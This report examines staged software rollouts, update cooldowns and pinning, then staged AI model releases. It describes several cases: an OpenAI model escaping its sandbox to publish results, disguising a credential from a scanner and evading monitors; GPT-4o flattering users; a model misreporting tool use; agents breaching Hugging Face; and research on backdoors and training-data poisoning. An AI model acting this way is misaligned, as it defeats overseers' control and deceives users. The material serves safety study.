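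Sensor releases come about once a month, so an N-2 sensor is two to three months old. Version 7.11 introduced the defect almost five months before the outage, so even customers on the most cautious of these policies had very probably installed it by then. The content that triggered the defect went to every connected Windows machine with version 7.11 or later, whatever its sensor policy. CrowdStrike pointed out afterwards that customers had "complete control over the deployment of the sensor", but that control would have protected only machines kept on a version older than 7.11.

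Customers now have similar choices for content. TechTarget reports that they can join an early-adopter programme, wait for general availability, or hold an update back. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a guide for administrators managing these settings through code, divides content into four categories. Customers who choose general availability can add a delay of up to 72 hours to each category. They can also pin a category to a named version, or pause any category except "system critical". Each policy can apply to a separate group of machines.

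On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's faulty content was available for 78 minutes. A machine with a one-hour delay would have received it at 05:09 UTC, 18 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. A machine with a two-hour delay would have avoided it, but only if other machines had crashed first and CrowdStrike had withdrawn the content just as quickly. If every customer had chosen a two-hour delay and CrowdStrike had no rollout rings of its own, all the machines would have started crashing at 06:09.

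Delaying updates also leaves a machine without the newest descriptions of attacks. The guide's example of a conservative policy for critical systems delays one category of update by 72 hours but immediately takes "rapid response" lists of what to allow or block.

### The arithmetic of staying behind

Suppose a vendor releases a new version on the first of every month. Ten per cent of its customers run the newest version, 60% stay one version behind and 30% stay two behind. One release introduces a defect that nobody fixes, so every later release has it too.

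| When the fault first appears | Customers who have the defect | Share of the fleet that fails |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival, or later in the first month | Those on the newest version | 10% |
| In the second month | Those on the newest version or one behind | 70% |
| In the third month or later | Everyone | 100% |

A defect that is five releases old hits the whole fleet even though customers run three different versions, because all three contain it. These policies give two months in which a fault can appear without stopping everyone. That is long enough to catch a defect that crashes a program at startup, but often too short for one whose trigger occurs on average once every 100 days. The chance that such a trigger first occurs in the first month is 26%, and in the second month 19%. In the remaining 55% of cases it first occurs later, and the whole fleet fails. On average, the first occurrence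 takes down 71% of the fleet.

Delaying an update prolongs customers' exposure to any defect the update repairs. If 10% of the fleet has installed a release that removes an old defect, the other 90% still have the defect. A month later, 30% still do. A mix of versions therefore protects a fleet from failing together only if some of those versions lack the defect. The number of versions in use is a poor guide to this, because successive releases of a program usually share most of their code.

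The 60% who stay one version behind can also fail together if they all use the vendor's default policy, because they then all move to the next version on the first of the month. That version has had a month of use by then, so the move is much safer than an untested push. But a fault that affects only hospitals will still reach the 60% undetected if the early 10% includes no hospitals. The vendor could reduce this risk by spreading the group's moves over two or three weeks.

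### Cooldowns for open-source packages

Programmers who build on open-source software have recently adopted a policy of this kind on a large scale. Most programs include other people's packages from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript. Dependabot, a tool from the code-hosting company GitHub, watches for new versions and proposes each one to the projects that use the package. Fast updates also help attackers. In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up his login details and published malicious versions of about a dozen popular packages. The community found them after about two hours, but an automatic tool needs only minutes to fetch a new release.

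A cooldown makes the tool wait some days before it takes a new release. William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 and examined ten prominent attacks. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of them had windows of opportunity shorter than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases.

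Both samples are small and consist of attacks that became famous partly because somebody noticed them. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, eight out of ten would fit a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites an older study by Ohm and others that put the average time before a malicious package was reported and taken down at 209 days. The gap may arise because far more people watch popular packages than obscure ones, in which case a cooldown helps most with popular packages.

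A cooldown has the same limits as a bake time. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor in a release, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. An attacker who knows that most projects wait three days can write code that stays inactive for four days, although a scanner that reads the code may still find it.

### How defaults gather customers into one group

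Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, looked at 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the cooldown setting, 135 (9%) had adopted it, and none of these had dropped it entirely. Dependabot lets a project set different delays for large and small updates, but each of these finer settings appeared in fewer than 10% of the configurations. Nearly all had a single general delay, which was seven days in 64.3% of those cases.

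Of the 75 projects that adopted a cooldown, or update delay, purely for security, 43 did so because a program that checks configuration files had warned them. Tanaka and colleagues excluded another project because it had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, which caused no delay.

In the summer of 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait Dependabot's default. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists npm, Yarn, Bundler and several other tools that had similar features by early September. A release published at noon on Monday becomes eligible at noon on Thursday for every project that keeps the default. Projects differ in when they check for updates and when somebody accepts the proposed update, so they don't all change at once. But if nobody catches a fault in the first three days, a very large group of projects starts to receive it on the fourth.

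### Who tests first?

Waiting to update works only if others don't wait, as Beattie and colleagues admitted about security patches. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson, 2026) objects on moral grounds that people who haven't configured a cooldown serve as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for those who have. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Woodruff's reply that security companies, which earn money by finding malicious packages quickly, do most of the testing. Woodruff also expects that some people will always want the newest version.

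Woodruff's answer is convincing for malicious code, because a scanner can examine a package without anyone installing it in a working system. It is weaker for ordinary faults, such as a new version that loses records when a disk is full. No security company is paid to look for these, so somebody has to run the new version and suffer the loss before the fault is found. If everyone waits seven days to update, the fault is found seven days later.

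Paterson proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would hold every new release for some days while scanners and volunteers tested it, before giving it to everyone else. Debian, a free operating system, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" version. A queue protects people who have configured nothing and gives maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make. It resembles a staged rollout with a volunteer canary. But if each release left the queue for everybody at once, a fault that the volunteers missed could still reach everyone together, so the registry would still need rings.

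Both systems need an exception for urgent fixes. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) reports that Dependabot exempts security updates from its delay and proposes them as soon as a public warning about the old version appears. Tying the exception to a warning is safer than letting publishers mark their own releases as urgent, since an attacker with stolen login details would mark a malicious release as urgent too. One of Brockmeier's readers objects that anybody can issue such a warning, and another replies that an attacker would hardly want to draw that much attention to the release.

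### What it costs to stay behind

A study by He and colleagues examined the effects of pinning in npm. They reconstructed which packages a large sample of projects would have installed over a year, once with the projects' own settings and once with every direct dependency pinned to an exact version. Pinning raised the average number of outdated packages that developers would have to update by hand from 6.0 to 8.8, and the number with known security flaws from 2.1 to 2.7. These figures assume that nobody updated a pinned package during the year, so a team that updated regularly would have fewer of both.

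On average, pinning barely reduced the number of packages that could change without warning, from 432 to 428. A project pins only the packages it chose itself, and those bring in others with looser version rules. For projects with more than 498 packages in total, pinning increased the exposure to unannounced changes. When a pinned version conflicts with the version another package requires, npm can install both, and each may bring in further packages. An application can freeze everything with a lock file, a complete list of exact versions, but a package can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it.

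Coordinated pinning was more promising in a simulation by He and colleagues. The maintainers of 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies, reviewed every update immediately and recognised every malicious one. This reduced the average spread of an attack by nearly 30%, and by up to 75% if npm let packages pass their frozen lists on. Assuming perfect reviewers is generous, but the result suggests that a few well-funded testers could protect more people than millions of separate pins.

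Letting customers choose when to update also makes more work for vendors, who have to maintain several versions at once. After the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike had to adapt its repair to every Windows sensor version from 7.11 onwards. Each additional version needs its own tests, and a fix that is safe in one may fail in another.

To limit this work, vendors eventually end support for old versions, and a retirement date can make many customers update at the same time, which pinning had avoided. Suppose 2,000 companies use a version that its vendor will switch off on 1 June, with 60 days' notice. If they moved at an even pace, about 33 would move each day. If half of them wait until the last five days, 200 will move on each of those days, and the vendor will have little time to learn from the first ones. The vendor could spread the moves out again by giving groups of customers different retirement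 dates. It could also switch the old version off for an hour at a time in the preceding weeks, so that companies that had missed the notice would find out they depend on it while they could still go back.

### The dispute about software monoculture

Running different versions of one program is a mild form of diversity. Security experts have long argued about a stronger form, in which organisations use entirely different programs. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a position paper by Dan Geer and six other specialists, warned that the world's dependence on Microsoft's software was dangerous because one attack could work almost everywhere. *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) compares such a monoculture to a field of identical crops, which needs ever more energy and fertiliser to survive.

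Freedom to Tinker (2004) argues that a common product is at greater risk because it is a more attractive target and because malicious software spreads faster when most of the machines it tries to infect are vulnerable. It calls this additional risk the "monoculture penalty".

Birman and Schneider (2009) argue in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that this view is oversimplified, and that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence given how attackers would react. Automated diversity means that a computer makes each copy of a program slightly different inside, for example by arranging its memory in a random order. An attack that relies on a fixed memory address then fails on most copies, while administrators still have only one product to learn.

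Schneier helped write *CyberInsecurity* but later found flaws in its argument, as he explains in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He writes that a single operating system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two systems run by people who know each of them less well. He adds that biological diversity comes from hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes, so two products are little better than one. In a later article for ACM Queue, Geer called the question of whether identical computers help or harm security both the most valid argument and the most "head-scratching" one.

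This dispute is about attackers, and the case for using two products is stronger against accidents. An attacker can prepare a separate attack for each product, but there is no reason to expect an accidental fault in one to appear in the other. Suppose each product has a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops every copy, independently of the other. If all the machines run one product, there is a 1% chance per year that they all stop. If half run each product, the chance that both products fail in the same year is 0.01%, although the chance that at least one fails rises to about 2%. The expected number of stopped machines is the same, but a hospital is much better off with half its computers running than with none. Microsoft's second gateway system gave Teams this kind of protection in November 2026.

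Automated diversity, by contrast, does little to prevent accidental failures. Rearranging the memory of each copy of Google's Service Control would not have prevented its June 2025 crash, because every copy would still have had the same faulty instruction.

### Pinning an AI model

A company that builds a product on somebody else's AI model faces a similar choice, because each request has to name a model. It can name a snapshot, which is a fixed version whose name often includes a date. Providers may also offer a moving name, which points to whichever version they currently recommend. For example, OpenAI offered the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` alongside the moving name `gpt-4o`.

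When the provider points a moving name at a new version, every customer who uses that name switches to that version without doing anything. If the new version tends to add a polite sentence before the data a program asked for, thousands of programs that expect only data may fail within minutes. The provider can avoid this by gradually increasing the share of requests sent to the new version. Customers with a snapshot are unaffected and can test the new version on their own tasks before switching. They need to test it because a change that improves most answers may still break a particular customer's product.

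Providers eventually retire snapshots, however. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and OpenAI gave users of its GPT-4.5 preview three months, from April to July. Providers can change these periods, so customers need to check the current retirement date for each snapshot they use. Sixty days is short for a hospital or bank that must validate a new model before using it. Customers who wait for the deadline all switch within the same few days, usually to the same successor.

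A snapshot also freezes less than its name suggests. It fixes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but a customer's results depend on other parts of the service as well:

- The provider can change its filters, or any instructions it adds to each conversation.
- The serving software divides the calculations among processors, and a fault there can spoil the answers of an unchanged model.
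- The model may use outside material, such as search results. Paterson points out that AI agents now download files of instructions that other people wrote, which makes those files a dependency like any package.

A change to a shared filter can therefore reach customers on every snapshot at once, much as CrowdStrike's content reached customers on N, N-1 and N-2. This is also useful, because if somebody finds a way to make an old snapshot explain how to build a weapon, the provider can block the requests without waiting for each customer to move to a newer one.

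A customer can detect some of these changes by sending the same test questions to its pinned model every day. Suppose the model normally answers 95% of 400 questions correctly. Chance typically moves the daily result by about one percentage point, so a fall to 94% could be chance, but a fall to 90% would be a clear sign that something besides the weights had changed. The customer would still have to ask the provider what changed, and couldn't return to the previous filter or serving software unless the provider had kept it available.

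## How are AI model versions released in stages, and what have the stages caught?

AI developers usually release a new model version to their own staff first, then to selected customers or a small share of users, and then to everyone. In 2026, OpenAI's internal stage exposed a model that worked around its security restrictions. But staged releases failed to catch a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and several faults at Anthropic that made answers worse for days or weeks. A model that behaves badly usually keeps answering, so crash reports and error counts look normal.

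### Finding faults and restricting abilities

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through some stages meant to find faults and others meant to keep most people from using a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before employees may use them. Alignment means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI also tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

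On 3 September, OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that a day later Plus subscribers had access in the agent products Work and Codex, but not in ordinary chat. For large companies, Astra stayed off until an administrator enabled it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. One day is long enough to notice crashes or overloaded servers, but short for judging a change in the model's behaviour.

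OpenAI used a separate series of stages to control what Astra would do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The public version, which OpenAI released quickly, refuses such work.

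A canary group meant to find faults should resemble the whole fleet, including users who are careless, lonely or fourteen years old. A group that receives a dangerous ability should instead consist of people the company has reason to trust, so it will deliberately differ from the fleet. A month without trouble among security professionals is good evidence that they did not misuse the model, but weak evidence about how the model responds to teenagers.

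The older purpose of staged release was to restrict access to a model. In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use its text generator GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading text, so it published the smallest version in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Each stage released a different model, so the earlier stages could not have revealed a fault that existed only in the largest. Nobody could roll back copies that others had downloaded, either. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview differently, giving it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

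For routine updates, OpenAI's process in 2025 ended with something closer to an ordinary canary release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version first went through automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, then safety tests and hands-on trials by experienced staff. Finally, a small number of users received it in an A/B test, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

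### The parts around the model

Customers who pin a model snapshot can still be affected by changes to the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation), filters, default settings, tools and serving software.

Developers stage some of these parts more than others. Anthropic ordinarily sends changes to its serving software to small canary groups first. In April 2026, after three changes that might make Claude less capable had gone wrong, it promised for the first time to roll out all such changes gradually, including changes to prompts. Customers can stage tools themselves. For example, OpenAI lets an organisation limit Astra to approved websites and desktop applications at first and widen the list later.

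Instructions can change a model's behaviour as sharply as new training can. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In a public apology, xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied the bot's instructions and said that the underlying language model was not at fault. The change was active for 16 hours. Grok had instructions to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people. The effects were plain to anyone who read the replies, so trying the change on a small share of replies and having someone read them would probably have caught the problem.

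### An update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was harder to catch because it made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

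The automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

A larger canary would have made this mistake more likely, because more ratings show more precisely which version people rate higher, and that was the wrong thing to measure. Suppose 70% of ratings for the old version were thumbs-up and 72% for the new, flattering one (invented figures). With 1,000 ratings for each version, chance typically moves the difference by about two percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. With 100,000 ratings each, chance moves it by only about 0.2 points, so the flattering version is clearly ahead.

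The A/B test was also not very independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the training had worked. The model could therefore do well on the test without having improved in other ways.

OpenAI rolled the update out on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April and watched early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Everyone had received the new version about two days before the company recognized the problem.

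A slower rollout would have helped only if a smaller group of users could have revealed the problem. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy a compliment at first and find it hollow days later, and a longer trial could record that change. But the people most harmed by the flattery may never find it hollow, in which case their ratings would not turn negative however long the trial lasted.

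### Faults in the software that runs the model

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's model Claude gave some users worse answers, although nobody had retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the model.

The first began on 5 August, when some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across the servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that happened, later messages in the conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people were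 affected much more than others.

A second fault appeared on 25 August, when an incorrect setting occasionally made the model produce words it should almost never produce. For example, an answer to a question in English could have a Thai greeting in the middle.

The third came from a repair that exposed an older defect:

1. For each word or part of a word (a token), Claude calculates how probable every possible next token is, and the serving software picks from the most probable ones.
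2. On Google's TPU chips, some of this arithmetic ran at higher precision than the rest. Different steps could disagree about which token was the most probable, and the best one sometimes dropped out. Anthropic found a form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.
3. In late August 2025, engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
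4. The workaround had also been hiding a defect in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain combinations of model and workload, the method now returned completely wrong results.

This third fault fits the pattern of a latent defect, triggered by the removal of the workaround. It was also unusually hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

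Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to one cause.

Averages would have hidden the first fault in any case. Suppose Claude normally completes 90% of test tasks, but only 70% on the wrong servers (these figures are also invented). If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall result falls from 90% to 89.84%. An engineer would need to run about 280,000 tasks before the change and as many after it for that drop to be twice as large as the usual effect of chance. Comparing the two types of server, instead of a canary with a control, would take only about 30 tasks on each type.

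Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations. It also planned to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where they can detect a fault that grows weeks after release.

### When staff use a different version

Seven months later, Anthropic had three more overlapping faults, this time in Claude Code and related products. The changes that caused them had all passed internal checks, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

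On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default for how long Claude reasons before it answers, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the change had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter on most tasks. Users disagreed with the choice, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. No test had failed, but the company had misjudged what its customers wanted.

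On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce computing costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had done things. Anthropic didn't catch the bug through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, or use by its own staff.

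Staff use was poorly suited to catching this fault, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated internal experiment also made the fault harder to reproduce, and a separate display change suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers receive.

Counting cache misses might have exposed the bug sooner. Claude Code normally keeps the earlier part of a conversation in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. The repeated deletions made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers complained that they were using up their allowances too fast. Comparing resumed sessions with and without the change would probably have shown a large difference in cache misses, without anyone having to judge whether Claude seemed forgetful.

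The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its messages short. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop of that size is easy to miss because, in a test of 500 tasks with an 80% success rate, it is hardly larger than the usual random variation.

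### An internal stage that found its fault

The internal stage worked better for an OpenAI model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave its own staff limited access and monitored what the model did. When the model ran into a restriction, it kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

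In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and then published the results on a public website. In another, it disguised an access credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed such behaviour, partly because each action could look acceptable on its own.

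OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can stop a session. Engineers then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

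This is the clearest success among these cases, because a small group encountered the fault and the company changed the model before releasing it more widely. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI and does not include how many employees had access or how many incidents occurred.

Some effects also reached people outside the company, even though the model had few users. The model's results were for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. Copying a training method did no obvious damage, but a rollback could not undo it, and could not have retrieved a password or a stolen file either. The number of users is a fair measure of how much harm a bad version of a chatbot can do, but an agent with internet access can affect outsiders even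 if it has only one user.

A more serious failure in 2026 happened before any release stage. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it already used for the public would have prevented this. Testing, which ought to be the safest stage, therefore had weaker protection than public release. Starting in a test environment with few protections makes sense for software that can only crash, but an agent needs its strongest protections there because that is where developers know least about it.

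For Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all external use in which the model works with tools. The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning the model writes as it works, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI has seen evasion mostly in such tests, but the result weakens the assurance gained when monitors find no problems during an internal stage.

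### Replaying old conversations before release

OpenAI has also added a stage that involves no users. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. Engineers take recent conversations, stripped of identifying details, and replace the old model's last answer with one from the new model. Another model then checks the new answers for misbehaviour. The method resembles the traffic teeing that Google uses for ordinary software, except that it uses past requests instead of live ones.

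Ordinary conversations have an advantage over specially written tests because a model can often tell that it is being tested and may then behave better. GPT-5.2 classified real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, but it recognised some traditional tests almost every time.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares the replay's forecasts with what happened after release. In 13 comparisons where a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for the misbehaviours whose rates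 changed most.

Its largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They also show that a replay would have found this behaviour in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, before its release, but they did that analysis after the release.

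A replay will probably miss very rare faults. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The replay also covers only the model's next answer, so it can't show how a person is affected after the model has agreed with them for weeks. It could have compared how often the old and new versions of GPT-4o flattered people, but only if somebody had told the grading model to look for flattery.

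### Choosing what to measure

The table shows how long each faulty change stayed in use, from the start of its release to the start of the reversal or fix.

| Change | Who was exposed | Checks beforehand | Time until reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users generally | Automatic tests, expert trials, small A/B test | 4 days |
| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | Readers of its replies on X | Not reported | 16 hours |
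| Claude requests on wrong servers, August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Usual process of benchmarks, spot checks and canaries | 30 days |
| Claude's stray characters, August 2025 | Some requests to three models | Same usual process | 8 days |
| Claude's token selection, August 2025 | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | Same usual process | 9 days for Haiku 3.5 |
| Claude Code's shorter reasoning, March 2026 | Users who kept the default | Internal tests | 34 days |
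| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour | Reviews, automatic tests, staff use | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limits, April 2026 | Claude Code users | Several weeks of internal tests | 4 days |

The fastest of these reversals took 16 hours, longer than the first two waiting periods in a typical Amazon release combined. Some of these delays came from the choice of measurements, not because the faults were slow to appear. A program can, within minutes, count the Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic added a test of that kind after the fault.

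Flattery takes more work to measure, but a tester could write 1,000 conversations in which someone proposes an obviously bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine because of a dream, and count how often each version encourages it. If the old version does so in 5% of cases and the new one in 15%, the new version flatters more, whatever its thumbs-up ratings. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looks good.

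The company could also turn expert testers' opinions into a measurement. It could show each of 100 testers an old and a new answer without labels, and ask which one agrees with the user against the evidence. If the versions are equally honest, about 50 testers will choose the new one, typically give or take five by chance. If 70 choose it, the company has stronger evidence of a problem than a feeling that something is slightly off.

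Users' opinions misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, but at Anthropic users noticed the serving faults and the forgetful sessions while the company's own evaluations still looked normal, so users' opinions are not a poor guide in general. In almost all of these cases, one source of evidence was favourable while another was not. When sources disagree like this, a developer could hold the rollout at its current stage until somebody has explained the disagreement, even if the favourable evidence comes with larger numbers.

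## Which failures of a deployed AI model would a staged release miss?

A staged release would probably miss behaviour that is extremely rare, that is triggered by a condition all copies encounter at the same time, or that appears only when many copies interact. All copies of a model version have the same weights, so any defect in the weights is in every copy once the rollout ends. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was easier to catch in principle, because it affected ordinary conversations from the first day.

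### Behaviour too rare for the canary

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every ten million conversations, and its users have 100 million conversations a day. The earlier formula for independent faults gives how long each stage must run to have a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer.

| Share of conversations | Dangerous answers per day | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
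|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 30 days |
| 10% | 1 | 3 days |
| 100% | 10 | 7 hours |

If a model would give ten dangerous answers a day after full release, a developer who runs a 1% canary for a week will probably see at most one. Ten bad answers a day hardly matter if they are garbled recipes, but they do matter if they are workable instructions for making a poison.

These times are for a monitor that detects every dangerous answer. They would double if it detected only half. False alarms are a bigger problem. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day in the canary, or about a thousand for every real case.

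Developers can estimate some of these risks before any dangerous answer appears. A model's answers to the same question vary, so a question that gets a safe answer today may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability. The paper estimates it by sampling many answers to the same question or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular dangerous answer. It then examines how the highest elicitation probability rises as more questions are tested.

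If the highest probability of a dangerous answer among *n* questions is 10^(−*k*), then *k* tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of questions. For example, if the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, *k* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should then fall to about 2.7 among 10,000 questions and 1.8 among 100,000, which are chances of roughly one in 460 and one in 60.

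Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across a wider range of test sizes. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

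Going from a 1% canary to full release is also a hundredfold increase, so the method suits a staged release. However, the researchers did not test it on anything close to 100 million conversations, and its forecasts could be off by a factor of ten, so a forecast chance of 1% could really be 0.1% or 10%. The developer also has to know which behaviour to look for. The method assumes that later questions will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can make the test questions more realistic but can't account for changes over time.

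### Conditions that every copy meets together

Suppose a large bank fails one morning, and 5% of that day's 100 million conversations are about whether savings are safe. If the model tells people to withdraw all their money in a fifth of those conversations, it gives that advice a million times in one day. The canary release would have missed this because no bank failed while it was running.

This example is invented. The best evidence that a model can carry a dormant defect comes from researchers who planted one, called a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully in certain other situations. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), one trigger for the harmful behavior was the current year in the system prompt.

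Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, whereas an outsider would have to slip documents into the web text that developers collect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when trained with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so a larger training set did not dilute the poison enough to protect the model.

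The study did not test whether such a trigger survives post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or an agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths can occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker does not need access to the machines to set off the trigger.

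For 92.7% of requests with this trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. (If all the requests were alike, an 8% chance per try would be enough to produce that figure.) It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size, so those tests would not have revealed the defect. The smaller models issued the command less often. The largest had only 4 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in much bigger commercial models.

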